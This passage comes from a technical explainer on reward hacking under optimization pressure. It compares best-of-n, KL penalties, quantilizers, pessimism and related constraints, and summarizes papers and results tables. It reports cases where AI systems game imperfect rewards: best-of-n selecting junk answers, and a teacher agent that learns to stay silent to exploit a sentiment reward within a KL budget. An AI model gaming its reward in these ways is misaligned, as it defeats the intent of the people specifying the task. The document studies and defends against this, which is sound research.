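policy(y) = reference(y) × max(0, [score(y) − λ]/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The program follows these steps:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and use their scores to estimate λ.
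2. Consider responses one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its density ratio under the formula.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one more draw if none is accepted.

In the three-answer problem with β = 0.1, λ is 0.009. The ratios are 0 for the ordinary answer, 9.9 for the good one and 99.9 for junk. The program accepts junk whenever it appears and the good answer 9.9% of the time, but junk is so rare that 99% of accepted answers are good. It accepts about one draw in 100, so several hundred draws are enough, and more draws barely change the policy. By comparison, best-of-10,000 gives junk 63% of the time.

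With the right β, the shortfall is at most proportional to ε√C, which is the best possible bound. But the right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. For any fixed β, the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, although actual quality can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. The method needs roughly R/β draws, while sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way can take e^(R/β).

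The experiments show a clear benefit only with a weak reward model. This table gives the gain in accuracy over single samples, in percent, when the language model Phi-3-Mini solved grade-school math problems with a budget of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
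| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Huang and colleagues chose the best β for pessimism but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which tilts the comparison toward pessimism. They suspect the gaps are small because each answer is either right or wrong. For such tasks, their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

### Where best-of-n starts to fail

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, as n grows, average true value either moves in one direction or turns only once. This holds if true value rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, as in the three-answer problem. The paper states the theorem for any bounded true value, but adding a fourth answer to the problem gives a counterexample. If that answer has a reference probability of 10⁻⁸, a score of 11 and a true value of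 1, average true value rises to 0.99 at n = 60, falls to 0.01 at n = 1 million and climbs back to almost 1 at n = 1 billion.

When there is a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, can search for it using outputs that have both a score and a true rating. Someone must therefore rate a sample of outputs first.

They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a random number of extra responses, chosen from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as it is in a single draw from the original model. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method's KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for the same average score.

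Replacing each score with its rank among the reference model's samples produces such an even spread and also makes the KL penalty much safer. With ranks, the largest density ratio is about 1/β for small β, however extreme the original scores were. In the three-answer problem with β = 0.01 and ties broken at random, the KL policy would give the good answer 99% of the time and junk 1%. With the original scores, junk already takes over at β = 0.5.

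A program can also lower the scores of unusual responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) criticize inference-time pessimism as too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unusual, so they subtract the error from the response's score. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the OASST reward model.

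| Test | Score alone, best n | Score alone, n = 512 | Score minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and also helped on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, though the network had learned only from GSM8K problems. In the last column, the program ignores the reward model's score and picks the response with the smallest prediction error. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, this worked better than any method that used the score, so much of the benefit there came from choosing typical responses rather than from correcting a useful score.

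### Limits on steps and limits on outcomes

Robots can overoptimize in the same way. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, sampled up to 75 short action plans at a time from a robot policy and chose among them with a physics simulator into which they had deliberately introduced errors. Across 60 task cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. Chance may explain part of that drop, because the group had only 50 episodes per setting and the researchers highlighted it for its strong effect.

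Choosing randomly among the top candidates, with better-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped modestly. With one type of simulator error, it raised the safe completion rate from 48.7% to 53.0%.

The ratio limit for best-of-n gives almost no protection here because the robot chooses again every five control steps. An episode can include 40 choices, so a particular sequence of plans can become up to 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, times as likely as before.

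Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. A self-driving car might steer only slightly differently from a human at each moment and still end up on the sidewalk, where human drivers almost never go. They compare how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the policy and under the trusted policy, and penalize the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of frequencies.

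Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the score minus this penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this result, gives the required penalty strength as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and r is their correlation with true reward under the trusted policy. A more accurate score therefore allows a weaker penalty. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and chatbot training, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing visited situations led to higher true reward than penalizing actions alone. The approach requires training another network to estimate the divergence.

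### When the trusted model finds bad outputs plausible

All these constraints use a model to measure plausibility, and that model can be wrong. Suppose the reference probabilities in the three-answer problem were 0.8 for the ordinary answer, 0.1 for the good one and 0.1 for junk, with the same scores.

| Constraint | Junk at 0.01% under the reference | Junk at 10% under the reference |
|---|---|---|
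| KL penalty, β = 2 | 1.4% | 94% |
| Mixed penalty, β = 1 | 0.1% | 71% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.1% | 65% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Threshold, α = 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

The threshold and the quantilizer go from giving the best results to giving the worst. Their guarantees still hold, but the quantilizer's limit is now 10 × 10%, or 100%, which rules out nothing.

This happened in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which an agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral, a language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. With a total KL limit of 20 for the conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another language model, GPT-3.5, picked the untrained model's conversations as better 89% of the time.

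Most of the KL divergence came from the start of the silence. After a few empty replies, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them, so each further one added almost nothing to the KL. A per-token threshold might have blocked the first empty reply, but it would probably have allowed the later ones. The agent gave many empty replies even under a KL limit of 10, which lets it always do something the reference model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the reference model probably assigned this behavior too high a probability.

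With the same total KL limit, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, even though their average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking total KL instead of KL per token.

Contrastive decoding has a similar problem with repetitive text. Such text easily passes the threshold, so only the amateur's probability can lower its score. The method also uses the expert's probability twice, as the numerator of the ratio and to test plausibility. If the expert overestimates the probability of a bad token, that token gets a higher ratio and is more likely to pass the threshold.

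A filter that uses the same faulty predictions as the score can't catch the errors they share. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discarded every robot plan the simulator predicted to be unsafe. Under one type of simulator error, the number of unsafe plans that passed rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

One remedy is to use several models of human behavior. The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose considers every model that is still credible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. If one credible model gave junk 10% and another gave it 0.01%, the imitator would use 0.01%. As long as the true model is among the credible ones, a policy within a given KL of the imitator is also within that KL of the people it imitates. A group of separately trained models could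 approximate this, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all its members might overlook the same possibility.

### What each constraint guarantees

The final table applies when the optimizer finds the exact best solution and the setting (α, β, q or n) stays fixed while the score's errors grow without limit. R is the range of the scores. Loosening the setting far enough removes the protection in every case.

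| Constraint | What it limits | Where it applies | Limit as score errors grow | Judge of plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility threshold | Probability relative to the top token | Each token | Still excludes tokens below the cutoff, but can choose the least probable allowed token every time | Expert |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | Probability relative to the top action | Each action | Still excludes actions below the cutoff | Imitator trained on the log |
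| KL penalty | Average log ratio | Whole output | Ratio can reach e^(R/β), so no fixed limit | Reference model |
| Mixed penalty or inference-time pessimism | Average ratio | Whole output | Ratio can reach 1 + R/β, so no fixed limit, but growth is much slower | Reference model |
| Quantilizer | Every ratio | Each decision | Ratio stays at or below 1/q | Base distribution |
| Best-of-n | Every ratio | Each selection | Ratio stays at or below n | Model that generates the candidates |
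| DPO loss | Gap between two log ratios | Training pairs | No limit for unseen responses | Reference model |
| PPO clipping | Incentive to change a ratio further | Each token in one batch | No lasting limit, because the old policy changes with each batch | None, since it compares the policy only with its recent self |
| APG's cap on guidance | Length of each push | Each sampling step | Pushes can add up over many steps | Conditional model |
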